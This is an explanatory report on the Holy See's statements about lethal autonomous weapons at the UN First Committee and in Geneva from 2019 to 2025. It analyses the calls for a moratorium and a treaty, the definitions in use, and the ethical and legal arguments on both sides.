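# Holy See statements on autonomous weapons in the UN First Committee, 2019–2025

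## The Holy See at the United Nations and its position on autonomous weapons up to 2019

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church under the pope, speaks each October in the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security. In recent years it has spoken there about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2022 its New York mission called for a moratorium on them, a temporary halt while states negotiate a permanent rule, and it later supported concluding a treaty by 2026. The Holy See's separate mission in Geneva had been objecting to such weapons since 2013.

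### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Suppose an officer sends an armed drone to patrol a chosen stretch of border at set hours. The drone's software compares camera images with a stored profile of an enemy vehicle and fires when they match, without anyone checking the vehicle or approving the shot. Under most definitions in use, that drone is a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). It would not be one if it only marked the vehicle and waited for the officer's order to fire.

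States have not agreed on a legal definition of autonomous weapons, and their working definitions, collected by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch in a survey of national positions, differ. France defines autonomous weapons as those without any human supervision after activation. Greece adds that people must be unable to call off the mission and that the machine must be able to learn. Estonia includes any system, lethal or not, that can select and engage targets without human intervention. The Holy See defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that can identify, select and trigger action on a target without human supervision.

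These differences in definition determine what a ban would forbid. If the definition is narrow enough, a government can support a ban and keep all its existing weapons. Catholic News Service (2019) gave Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming missiles, as an example of a system already in service with autonomous targeting. A broad definition might cover it. Italy told other states in 2018 that existing automated weapons are not LAWS, and China maintained in 2019 that LAWS do not yet exist.

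### Observer in New York, full party in Geneva

The Holy See is a subject of international law distinct from the Vatican City State, and it concludes treaties and exchanges ambassadors as states do. It has never applied for UN membership but has been a permanent observer since 6 April 1964. The head of its New York mission has the title of Permanent Observer. The General Assembly confirmed this status in 2004. Holy See diplomats may speak in the Assembly's general debate and on any item of its agenda, circulate documents, reply to other delegations and co-sponsor drafts that refer to the Holy See. They may not vote, which Archbishop Celestino Migliore, then Permanent Observer, described as the Holy See's own choice. The Holy See can therefore urge states to adopt a resolution on autonomous weapons but cannot vote for it.

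The Holy See is, however, a full party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, through separate protocols for different types of weapon. It joined on 22 July 1997 and accepted the protocol on blinding lasers the same day. States had banned these lasers pre-emptively two years earlier. CCW parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block what a majority wants (Human Rights Watch, 2020). Formally, then, an objection from the Holy See would carry as much weight as one from Russia or the United States, which Human Rights Watch named as the main obstacles to regulation.

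The First Committee meets in October and early November. It opens with a general debate in which each delegation may raise any disarmament subject. Delegations then hold thematic discussions on one cluster of topics at a time, with nuclear and conventional weapons in separate clusters, and sponsors introduce their draft resolutions. The committee then votes on the drafts and sends those it adopts to the full General Assembly. A draft needs only a majority to pass, but the resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would.

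Speaking time in the First Committee is short. According to the United Nations' *First Committee 16th meeting* (2019), the verbatim record for 25 October, 35 member states and one observer were still waiting to speak on conventional weapons that morning. The chair limited national speakers to three minutes, enforced with a buzzer. A delegation therefore has to leave most of its positions out of any one speech, so silence on a subject is weak evidence that its position has changed.

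In Geneva the CCW parties could spend whole meetings on autonomous weapons. In 2013 they adopted a first mandate to discuss LAWS, and they held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 they replaced these with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, which first met in November 2017. By August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile were formally proposing negotiations on a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol), but the GGE did not agree to them. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, and Brazil complained in the First Committee that the outcome fell short of a clear mandate to negotiate.

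### The position in Geneva, 2014 to 2019

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's Permanent Observer in Geneva, addressed the first meeting of experts on 13 May 2014. He insisted that people must always have a meaningful part in decisions over life and death, and he urged states to act before the technology spread, as they had done with blinding lasers. Campaigners usually date the Holy See's call for a ban to that day. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017) gives the same date, and Human Rights Watch places the call in May 2014. Since the laser protocol is a ban, it is reasonable to read the speech as a request for another one, but Tomasi did not explicitly ask for it. The full text, in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), does not contain the words "ban" or "prohibit".

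Six months later, Tomasi (2014) made a procedural request in *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, asking the CCW parties to renew the mandate on LAWS and preserve an official record of the discussions. He explicitly called for a prohibition in April 2015, at the second meeting of experts. In that speech, published by Vatican Radio (2015), he called it wise to prohibit systems that have lethal capacity and also escape effective human control. He added that the objection was to this combination, and not so much to autonomy itself. 2015 is therefore the safer date for the first call for a prohibition, which was limited in scope from the start.

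How limited depends on what "effective control" means. The Geneva mission submitted a working paper on 7 April 2016 under the title *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The legal scholar Diego Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, drew three conditions from it. A machine is under meaningful human control if:

- a person supervises it closely enough to be able, at the least, to call off the attack
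- the operator knows all the courses of action open to it
- the environment in which it operates is known and closely bounded.

On this reading, a weapon can fail the test even with a person watching the screen, if it acts too fast for that person to intervene. Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, both from the Geneva mission's circle, used a different test in their editorial to *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a collection of the mission's documents edited by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi (2021). They proposed considering a prohibition on "innovative" armed robots, meaning machines that no human supervises in their programming, piloting or learning. They did not oppose LAWS that remain under human supervision. The Holy See had a clear demand by 2016, but it was still somewhat unclear which weapons the demand covered.

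Tomasi's main argument in 2014 was that decisions to kill require compassion and insight, which programmers cannot supply. A soldier, for example, may choose not to fire on a lawful target. Tomasi granted, for the sake of argument, that engineers might one day build a machine that complies with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires attackers to separate combatants from civilians (distinction) and to weigh civilian harm against military gain (proportionality). In his view, even full compliance would not be enough, because no human would have taken part in the decision.

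Tomasi also argued that although large states would develop these weapons first, others would copy them without much difficulty, and the inventors would lose their advantage, as they had with crossbows and drones. He warned that a government that puts none of its own soldiers in danger takes less political risk by going to war, so it may go to war sooner. He was also concerned that when an autonomous weapon violates the law, nobody may be sufficiently accountable. In 2015 he added that the authority that deployed the machine would remain responsible overall but could always blame a software bug, a technical failure or scrambled communications, and that this prospect of impunity could itself encourage the use of such weapons. Given the known logical limits of algorithms, he doubted that anyone could guarantee in advance that a complex program would never do what its user had forbidden.

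Other governments disagreed with the Holy See. Israel argued that future autonomous weapons might comply with the law better than human soldiers do, and Russia held that existing law already covers such weapons and needs no addition. If machines become more accurate and predictable, as Israel suggested they might, objections about errors lose force. Mauri made this point about technological objections in general, and considered the Holy See one of the few participants whose case did not depend on them. But he also found a weakness in its argument from compassion. IHL does not require a human soldier to spare a legitimate target, so the argument is moral and creates no legal duty.

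From 2018 the Martens Clause gave the Holy See's diplomats a partial legal basis for their moral objection to autonomous weapons. Delegates to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 adopted the clause as a compromise in a dispute over civilians who take up arms against an occupier, and later treaties repeat it, including the CCW in its preamble. Where no specific rule applies, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". If the public conscience rejects killing by machine, the moral objection gains some legal standing, though how much is open to dispute because the drafters deliberately kept the wording vague.

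Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, who had succeeded Tomasi in Geneva by April 2016, brought the clause into the GGE, alluding to it on 9 April 2018 without naming it. In the same speech, he warned more broadly that leaving fundamental questions about people and nations to autonomous systems would lead to dehumanization and weaken human fraternity (Crux, 2018). In August 2018, the Holy See named the clause in a statement and described it as a compass for the group's work.

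Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) reported that on 22 November 2018 Jurkovič asked the CCW parties at their annual meeting in Geneva to prohibit LAWS promptly, as they had prohibited other weapons, before LAWS became part of ordinary warfare. The speech also dealt with explosive and incendiary weapons (Vatican News, 2018). At the GGE on 26 March 2019 he returned to the legal argument and asked how autonomous weapons could ever respond to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. According to Catholic News Service, he told the group that removing human agency undermines the foundation of law as well as ethics, because law presupposes a person who can answer for an act.

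### The First Committee in October 2019

The Holy See did not raise these points in its First Committee statements that autumn. On 18 October 2019 Archbishop Bernardito Auza, still Permanent Observer in New York, delivered *General and Complete Disarmament* (Auza, 2019), which addressed nuclear weapons and did not mention LAWS. He recalled Pope Francis's condemnation of the possession as well as the use of nuclear weapons, asked nuclear-armed governments to reconsider plans to modernize their arsenals, and called for ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. He also regretted that the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, had been deadlocked for years.

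A week later, other delegations raised autonomous weapons in the conventional-weapons cluster. Brazil warned on 25 October that the time for regulating them was running out, and the Netherlands insisted on meaningful human control. *The illicit trade in small arms and light weapons* (Auza, 2019) again does not mention LAWS. It deals only with small arms, covering the UN programme against illicit trafficking, the recruitment of young people into armed groups, and education as a way to reduce the demand for weapons.

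The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2019), also dated 25 October, lists the Holy See among thirty countries calling for a ban. The Campaign's *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019) identifies 42 countries that raised the subject at that year's General Assembly, but the Holy See is not among them. The two lists are compatible because the first records positions and the second records speeches. Auza gave no reason for leaving the subject out. The most likely explanation is that the Geneva mission was already dealing with it. There was no sign of a change of policy in the seven months after Jurkovič's GGE speech.

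The Permanent Observer's statements carry his name even when someone else delivers them. According to the Holy See Mission's *Week in Review*, Monsignor Fredrik Hansen delivered the 18 October statement on Auza's behalf, as well as several others that week in other committees.

Pope Francis appointed Archbishop Gabriele Caccia as Auza's successor on 16 November 2019, after the First Committee had finished its work for the year. Caccia, an Italian who had been papal ambassador to Lebanon and then to the Philippines, took up his duties on 16 January 2020. The First Committee's October 2020 session was the first of his tenure. He remained Permanent Observer until 7 March 2026, when Pope Leo XIV named him ambassador to the United States.

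## 2020 to 2022: from a general warning about AI to a call for a moratorium

### The pope's address and Caccia's first statement

Pope Francis mentioned lethal autonomous weapons in a video message to the General Assembly on 25 September 2020, about three weeks before Caccia's first speech in the First Committee. This was the pope's first explicit comment on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *75th UN Assembly* (2020). The campaign thought the Vatican might be preparing to do more.

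In *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Francis*, Francis (2020) briefly mentioned autonomous weapons while regretting that states were losing the habit of working together. He called this loss more serious in light of new military technology such as LAWS, which "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare, detaching it further from human agency". He did not ask for a ban, a moratorium or a treaty. In a separate passage much earlier in the address, he said that people are free to limit and direct technology and should keep this in mind when they discuss AI. He then turned to jobs and robotization.

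In the Holy See's *Seventy-Fifth Session of the United Nations General Assembly* (2020), delivered on 19 October, Caccia cited the address for the pope's remark that the money spent on arms could serve development and the environment. He mentioned artificial intelligence once, alongside cyber technology, among the reasons the world had become more dangerous, but he did not mention autonomous weapons. Most of the speech was about nuclear arms. Caccia urged the United States and Russia to extend New START, the treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, and asked nuclear-armed states to pledge never to strike first. The mission's summary, the Holy See's *Archbishop Caccia at the First Committee General Debate* (2020), lists seven recommendations, none of which concerns LAWS.

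Stop Killer Robots counted 37 states that raised the subject in the First Committee that autumn. San Marino did so on the same day Caccia spoke. The Holy See is not on the campaign's list, so the pope's remark did not immediately change what his diplomats said there.

### One sentence in October 2021

A year later, on 13 October 2021, the mission did mention LAWS, in one sentence of a statement that also covered nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons and outer space. The Holy See's *First Committee Debate of the 76th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2021) states that the growing threat of armed drones and LAWS "underscores the urgency to address the ethical necessity to preserve human responsibility".

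The mission did not say what states should do about it. But in the preceding sentence it praised the CCW as a durable agreement with room to expand and mentioned the protocol on blinding lasers, so it may have had a similar protocol on LAWS in mind. The mission also grouped armed drones with LAWS. A person usually pilots an armed drone and decides when it fires, so the mission was apparently worried about more than machines that choose their own targets.

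Five days later the mission spoke again, on disarmament bodies, cybersecurity and regional disputes. That statement, the Holy See's *Seventy-sixth Session of the United Nations General Assembly* (2021), warns about hackers breaking into the control systems of nuclear weapons but does not address LAWS.

### The proposals in Geneva, December 2021

The Geneva mission was more specific when it told the GGE on 3 August 2021 that swarms of small "kamikaze" drones might misidentify their targets without direct human supervision, which could put civilians in cities at high risk. The National Catholic Reporter covered the statement in *'Killer robots' pose threat to innocent civilians* (2021).

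CCW parties met for their Sixth Review Conference from 13 to 17 December. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that a main question in the GGE's September talks was whether existing IHL is adequate for autonomous weapons. Most states wanted new law, but a minority thought the existing rules were sufficient. In the week before the conference, the group failed to agree on a way forward. *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) named the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia among the countries resisting regulation.

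The Holy See submitted a working paper on LAWS, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework*, to the conference as document CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it under 20 December 2021. The phrase "normative and operational framework" comes from the GGE's mandate, so the title ties the Holy See's ethical objections to a discussion that states had already agreed to hold. Holy See diplomats in Geneva were still citing the paper in August 2024.

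Monsignor John Putzer, the mission's chargé d'affaires, presented the Holy See's proposals to the conference in a speech on 15 December. He asked for human supervision of weapons that is adequate, meaningful and consistent, and he explained each word:

- Adequate supervision preserves ethical principles and ensures compliance with IHL.
- Meaningful supervision keeps the human person as the point of reference in research, development and use, even where no specific law applies. Putzer drew this from the Martens Clause.
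- Consistent supervision means that a weapon can never contradict what the human authority has set as the main purpose or result of the operation.

The requirement of consistency would give an engineer the most guidance, because it would rule out a weapon that can revise its own objectives while it operates. The requirement of adequacy gives less guidance, because it calls for enough supervision to comply with the law, and states disagree about how much is enough.

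Putzer also repeated the Holy See's call to start negotiations and, in the meantime, establish a moratorium on the development and use of LAWS. The Holy See had therefore already called for a moratorium in Geneva before it proposed one in the First Committee. Finally, he proposed an international organization for artificial intelligence, through which all states could share scientific and technical information for peaceful purposes. His wording closely follows Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives its parties a similar right concerning nuclear energy. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

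### The moratorium proposal of October 2022

In October 2022 the Holy See brought its call for a moratorium to New York, in its statement to the First Committee's general debate. After addressing nuclear arms, anti-satellite missiles and cyberattacks, it turned to other new technologies that put humanity at risk and quoted Francis's 2020 words on LAWS. It then urged states to consider a moratorium on developing and using LAWS while they negotiate a legal instrument that would bar LAWS from targeting humans and keep every weapons system under meaningful human control.

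The New York mission's wording was cautious, asking states only to consider a moratorium, whereas Putzer had called for establishing one. The phrase "development and use" also omits manufacture and export, so an arms company with a finished design could arguably continue both. The mission did not say whether the moratorium would end when negotiators agree on a text or when the treaty enters into force, which can be years later. It named no deadline, and adopted the 2026 date only after the UN Secretary-General had proposed it in 2023.

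Two examples help show what each part of the proposal would allow and forbid. The first is a small attack drone, sent after enemy soldiers, that finds and strikes them by itself after losing radio contact. A similar weapon may already exist. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales' *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity* cites a UN report on the conflict in Libya, which described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The second is an anti-missile battery, such as Iron Dome, set to fire at incoming rockets without waiting for its crew's approval.

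| Part of the proposal | Drone that attacks soldiers | Battery that attacks rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on development and use | No further development or use | The same, if the battery counts as a LAWS |
| Ban on targeting humans | Illegal, even if an operator could call the drone off | Legal, because the target is an object |
| Meaningful human control over all weapons | Illegal, because nobody controls the drone after it loses contact | Legal if the crew keeps enough control |

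A drone whose pilot approves every shot would remain legal throughout.

What the moratorium and the ban on targeting humans would cover depends on the definition of LAWS, which the statement does not give. Under the Holy See's own definition, a LAWS acts without human supervision, so the moratorium would not affect a battery whose crew watches it and can switch it off. But on that definition the ban would add nothing, because the rule on human control would already forbid every unsupervised weapon, whatever its target. The ban adds something only if LAWS also include weapons that select their targets under some human control.

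Human Rights Watch (2021) had published a clearer version of the same idea in August of the previous year. It called for a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control or that target humans, and a requirement to keep all other autonomous weapons under such control. The Holy See's sentence reads most naturally as a shorter version of this proposal.

The anti-missile battery is the harder case for the Holy See. Its moral objection hardly applies, since its main concern is with one person killing another and the battery targets unmanned rockets. Mauri leaves weapons aimed at objects out of his analysis because they are less morally sensitive, but he also reads the Holy See's 2016 standard as ruling out supervised weapons that act too fast for a person to react. Since a crew may have only seconds to stop an interception, the standard, applied strictly, could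 forbid a defensive weapon that is not meant to kill anyone. States could avoid this by exempting such systems, or by accepting the crew's decision to switch the battery on, over a known area, as sufficient control. The Holy See did not say in 2022 whether it would agree to either.

It also did not say whether a weapon that attacks a tank is targeting humans. A tank is an object, but it has a crew. A government that wanted to keep its anti-tank drones would probably argue that the ban does not cover them.

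Later that month, on 24 October, Caccia (2022) delivered the mission's statement on conventional weapons, *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia*. He spoke only about small arms and did not mention the moratorium. He supported the UN programme against illicit trafficking and the instrument for tracing illegal weapons, and he condemned those who grow rich from the trade.

### Can an autonomous weapon comply with the law of war?

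The Holy See's legal reason for the moratorium was that LAWS separate the human capacity for moral judgment from actions that can injure or kill, and so cannot comply with IHL. The argument needs a premise that the Holy See left unstated:

1. IHL requires human moral judgment in actions that may injure or kill (the unstated premise).
2. LAWS remove human moral judgment from those actions.
3. LAWS therefore cannot comply with IHL.

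This goes further than Tomasi, who had granted in 2014, for the sake of argument, that a machine might comply.

The law gives the unstated premise some support. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the duties of distinction and proportionality apply to each attack, as does a duty to take feasible precautions beforehand. Proportionality looks most like a moral judgment. A commander may have to decide whether the likely deaths of three villagers are excessive compared with the advantage of destroying a mortar, and the two have no common unit of measurement. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also addresses its main rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. But the Protocol does not expressly require a person to judge at the moment of firing.

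On the claim that LAWS remove judgment, *Warfare* (2026) points out that a human operator will already have decided to use the weapon, so one could say that the judgment merely happens earlier. This answer is reasonable for a battery that guards a known area of sky. It is much weaker for a drone that searches a town for six hours, because the officer who launched it cannot know who will walk into the street or try to surrender.

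Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to the argument in a different way, by comparing machines with real soldiers. He considers the current level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and thinks scientists should use technology to reduce it. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he predicts that robots will never be perfectly ethical in battle but will eventually behave more ethically than soldiers do. Reason's *Killer Robots* reports that one of his main grounds is that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure whether someone is a civilian, while a frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot.

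Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor" in 2009. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as a control module that holds the law of war and the rules of engagement for a particular operation and uses them to regulate what the robot may do.

More recent sources also compare autonomous weapons with human soldiers. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. This is evidence that people conceal violations, though it does not show that machines would commit fewer. In *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a speaker agreed on technical grounds that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL better than humans, then discussed how to improve their compliance and the obstacles to doing so.

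One reply is that the governor depends on how the robot classifies what it detects. If the robot mistakes a farmer with a shovel for a fighter with a rifle, the governor will apply the rules for combatants to a civilian. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* treats correct classification as the crucial question, and *Warfare* adds hacking, bias and software errors. These problems are serious for any army that wants to field such a weapon soon, but they are a poor basis for a permanent ban because, as Mauri argued, engineers may eventually solve them. Arkin expects the work to take considerable time, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous robotic weapons could reduce civilian casualties* he does not oppose removing the weapons from the battlefield if international society decides to.

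In its April 2024 *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, the Holy See's New York mission said that LAWS can never be morally responsible subjects capable of complying with the law. This objection applies whatever their error rates. On this view, a machine may do what the law requires without complying with it. Arkin could accept this and answer that the commander, not the machine, complies with the law by choosing the weapon likely to harm the fewest civilians.

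His answer seems right, but only if the commander understands the weapon and can answer for what it does. CCW states have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The 2022 argument therefore supports the demand for meaningful human control better than it supports the conclusion that no autonomous weapon could be lawful.

A ban on targeting humans needs a further argument, since a well-controlled weapon might attack only lawful targets. The Martens Clause could supply one, and Putzer had used it in 2021, but the Holy See did not mention it in the 2022 statement. Others rely directly on morality. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a contributor's post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls killing by machine a moral line and objects that talk of "acceptable risk" can hide what people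 are deciding. If the post is right, killing by machine would be wrong even if Arkin's robots made fewer mistakes.

The Holy See has kept both its premise about moral judgment and its demand for a moratorium. On 25 September 2025, its diplomats told the Security Council that LAWS lack the human capacity for moral judgment and that the Holy See therefore strongly supported an immediate moratorium, a firmer position than asking states to consider one (Holy See, 2025). They renewed the call at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026. By then, the United States was moving quickly to accelerate its military use of AI, including the development of autonomous weapons, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

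## 2023 to 2025: support for a treaty banning autonomous weapons by 2026

In 2022 the Holy See's New York mission used its own words to describe the treaty it wanted. From October 2023 it endorsed the treaty that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended three months earlier, but it quoted only the first part of his recommendation. The part it left out affects what the treaty would cover.

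### What the Secretary-General recommended

In July 2023 the United Nations published *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief in which Guterres set out proposals on war and security. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might strain or even erode existing law, and he called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". He recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026 that would:

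- prohibit LAWS that work without human control or oversight and that nobody can use in compliance with IHL
- regulate all other types of autonomous weapons.

The Holy See's *Statement at the General Debate of the First Committee* (2023), delivered on 11 October, welcomes this recommendation but ends the quotation at the word "oversight", omitting both the condition about IHL and the proposal to regulate other autonomous weapons. The mission did not restore either in the First Committee in the next two years.

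Without the condition, the ban may be broader. Suppose a navy releases an underwater drone into waters closed to civilian ships, where it attacks anything that sounds like an enemy submarine and nobody can recall it. No human controls the drone, but a military lawyer might well conclude that it complies with IHL. Guterres may have meant to ban only weapons that both lack human control and cannot comply with IHL, which is how the Associated Press understood him in a report The Star published as *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*. His treaty would then only regulate this drone, while the treaty in the Holy See's quotation would ban it. His wording could also mean that weapons without human control cannot comply with the law, in which case the cut changes nothing. The Holy See had maintained in 2022 that LAWS cannot comply, so it did not need the condition. The condition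 would matter a great deal to a government that agrees with Arkin that such weapons could comply.

Leaving out the proposal on regulation makes the treaty narrower. An anti-missile battery that its crew can switch off operates under human oversight, so neither the quoted ban nor any other rule in the quotation would cover it. In 2022 the mission had wanted meaningful human control over every weapons system. Most supporters of a treaty want both a ban and regulation. The ICRC (2026) calls this the "two-tier" approach and says the aim is to stop the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban them all. In October 2023 the ICRC and Guterres jointly asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

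The Holy See probably cut the quotation to save time, not because it objected to regulation. Vatican News (2024) reported that Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Permanent Observer in Geneva, urged the GGE in March 2024 to prioritize both prohibiting and regulating autonomous weapons. But a delegate who heard only the speeches in New York would have thought the Holy See wanted only a ban.

### The six statements

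In each year from 2023 to 2025, the Holy See's mission raised lethal autonomous weapons systems in both the general debate and the conventional-weapons discussion. All six statements support a treaty by 2026.

| Date and debate | What the treaty should do | Request until then | Main reason | Pope cited on LAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2023, general | Ban LAWS that work without human control or oversight | None | Only humans, who have a conscience, can ensure compliance with IHL | None |
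| 24 October 2023, conventional weapons | The same | Refrain from developing them | LAWS can never be morally responsible and violate the public conscience | None |
| 17 October 2024, general | Ban LAWS that work without human control or supervision | None | As in the 2023 general debate | Francis, but on the arms sector as a whole |
| 24 October 2024, conventional weapons | As in October 2023 | Refrain from developing them | As on 24 October 2023 | None |
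| 17 October 2025, general | Ban LAWS, which work without meaningful human control, to prevent their development and use | None | LAWS cross every legal, security, humanitarian and ethical boundary | None |
| 24 October 2025, conventional weapons | Ban LAWS | Refrain from developing or employing them | Machines must not decide over life and death; comparison with landmines | None |

The Holy See spoke on the last day of the 2024 general debate, according to the United Nations press summary *Prospect of Giving Machines Autonomy to Inflict Harm Raises Serious Moral Concerns*, and the First Committee's report gives that day as 17 October. Independent Catholic News' *Holy See decries record-high military expenditure* dates Caccia's conventional-weapons statement to 24 October.

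The interim request for a moratorium appears only in the conventional-weapons statements. In 2022, by contrast, the Holy See made the request in the general debate and did not mention LAWS in its conventional-weapons statement two weeks later. A reader of only one of the two statements in a given year can therefore easily but mistakenly conclude that the Holy See had dropped a demand.

### "Refrain" and "moratorium"

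None of the six statements contains the word "moratorium", but the Holy See continued to call for one elsewhere. On 26 September 2023, two weeks before the first of these statements, its foreign minister, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, asked the General Assembly for a moratorium "pending the conclusion of negotiations", as The Star reported. The moratorium would therefore end when negotiators finished the text, whereas in 2022 the mission had not specified when it would end. Gallagher also repeated two of Putzer's proposals from 2021, for adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight and for an international organization for AI.

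In *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, delivered to the GGE in Geneva on 26 August, Balestrero (2024) said that an immediate moratorium on development and use was most urgent. Two months later, the New York mission asked states only to refrain from developing LAWS. A state that already had such weapons could have complied and still used them. The omission of use matters because Balestrero had just complained that battlefields were becoming testing grounds for new weapons.

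On 25 September 2025 the Holy See asked the Security Council for a moratorium on both the development and use of LAWS. On 24 October it said that all states "must refrain from developing or employing" LAWS, whereas in earlier years it had urged them only to refrain from development. This change made the two requests nearly the same in substance.

States normally agree on a moratorium together, while each state can refrain by itself. That makes the First Committee's version easier to act on but riskier for the state that acts first. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that some countries feared a binding rule would restrict them while their enemies or armed groups went on building the weapons. That fear is stronger if a government has to stop alone, and the mission did not address it.

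### "Controlled solely by humans"

The Holy See's oddest wording came in the 2024 general debate, when it called for norms to ensure "that lethal autonomous weapons are controlled solely by humans". Two sentences later, it strongly welcomed a treaty to ban LAWS that operate without human control. In 2023, the mission had wanted to ensure "that deadly weapons remain only in the hands of humans".

The Holy See defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that no human supervises, so a LAWS under sole human control is a contradiction by that definition. If the term is wider, the Holy See seems to accept in this sentence that such weapons will exist, provided that people control them. A government could quote the sentence to defend an autonomous weapon with an operator at a screen. The word "solely" could weaken that defence, since software that picks the moment of firing arguably has some of the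 control.

The statement is probably best read as a two-tier proposal, under which states would ban weapons that nobody controls and keep the others under human control. The change may also be an editing accident, because the rest of the passage closely follows the 2023 text. The mission softened one other phrase, saying that giving machines the power to kill raised "serious legal and moral concerns", where in 2023 it had called this "morally abhorrent". But a week later the Holy See repeated its 2023 demand that states not develop LAWS, so the milder language does not show a new policy.

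The mission called for a stricter ban in 2025. On 17 October Caccia described LAWS as weapons "which operate without meaningful human control" and asked for a ban on them. In 2023 and 2024 the proposed ban had covered weapons without control "or oversight" (or "supervision"), which is an easier standard for a weapon to meet. For example, an operator who watches forty drones at once and has two seconds to stop each strike has some oversight, so the drones could escape the earlier proposal. They would probably fall under the 2025 one, because it would be hard to call the operator's control meaningful.

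### What the popes taught, and what the diplomats cited

All six statements quote a pope, but almost always on subjects other than LAWS, such as nuclear weapons and the profits of the arms trade. The exception came in the 2024 general debate, when the Holy See introduced its remarks on AI and weapons with a line from Pope Francis's message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, that "there can be no escaping serious ethical questions related to the armaments sector". The line is about the arms sector as a whole, but elsewhere in the message Francis called research on LAWS a cause for grave ethical concern and wrote that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects.

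The mission had used nearly the same phrase about moral responsibility in the Holy See's *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2023), more than two months before the date of the pope's message. In August 2024 Balestrero said that humans have a unique capacity for moral judgement that no set of algorithms can replicate, citing the Holy See's own 2021 working paper. In September 2025 the Holy See used almost the same words but cited *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education had issued in January 2025. Some of the teaching on LAWS therefore seems to have started with the diplomats rather than the popes.

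Francis made his most direct appeal on 14 June 2024, when he urged the G7 leaders in Italy to reconsider the development and use of LAWS "and ultimately ban their use". He added that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. According to Catholic World Report's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots*, he made a similar call at a conference on AI ethics in July. Balestrero opened his August speech with the G7 appeal, but the New York mission never cited the appeal in the First Committee. In October 2025 the mission said that decisions over life and death "must not be surrendered to machines". This resembles Francis's appeal, but Tomasi had defended the same idea in Geneva in 2014, so it may not have come from the G7 speech.

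The pope and the mission also differed in emphasis. Francis wanted to ban the use of the weapons and reconsider their development. That October, his diplomats in New York asked states to stop developing LAWS but did not mention their use in the period before a treaty.

Both of the Holy See's October 2025 statements, the second of which came a week after the first and dealt with conventional weapons, quote Pope Leo XIV, who had succeeded Francis in May. The quotation is from an address of 26 June in which he deplored propaganda for building up arms. He was not speaking about autonomous weapons there. In the Security Council, the Holy See cited Leo only for a general point about AI, from a summit message signed by his Secretary of State. The October statements are evidence of the Holy See's policy under Leo, but not of anything he himself had said about LAWS.

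### The argument from moral responsibility

In 2023 and 2024 the mission told states not to develop LAWS because such weapons can never be morally responsible subjects. That is true, but the argument also needs the premise that no human is responsible when a LAWS kills someone. Without that premise, it would apply equally to rifles, which nobody wants to ban for that reason.

The natural objection is that the commander is responsible. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt armed men in a valley, and it kills a shepherd carrying a staff. If the commander knew that the software confuses staffs with rifles, a court can punish the commander for recklessness. If careful testing had given no hint of the problem, the commander is in much the same position as a gunner whose shell falls short because of a faulty fuse, which people treat as an accident and not as a reason to give up artillery.

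The Holy See could reply that the gunner chose a target and missed it, whereas the drone hit its target but no person had chosen the shepherd. In Geneva, Balestrero used a distinction from Francis's G7 speech. Machines make technical choices between options, but only people make decisions, which in ethical matters weigh values and duties as well as outcomes. On this view, nobody decided to kill the shepherd, although the commander decided to send the drone.

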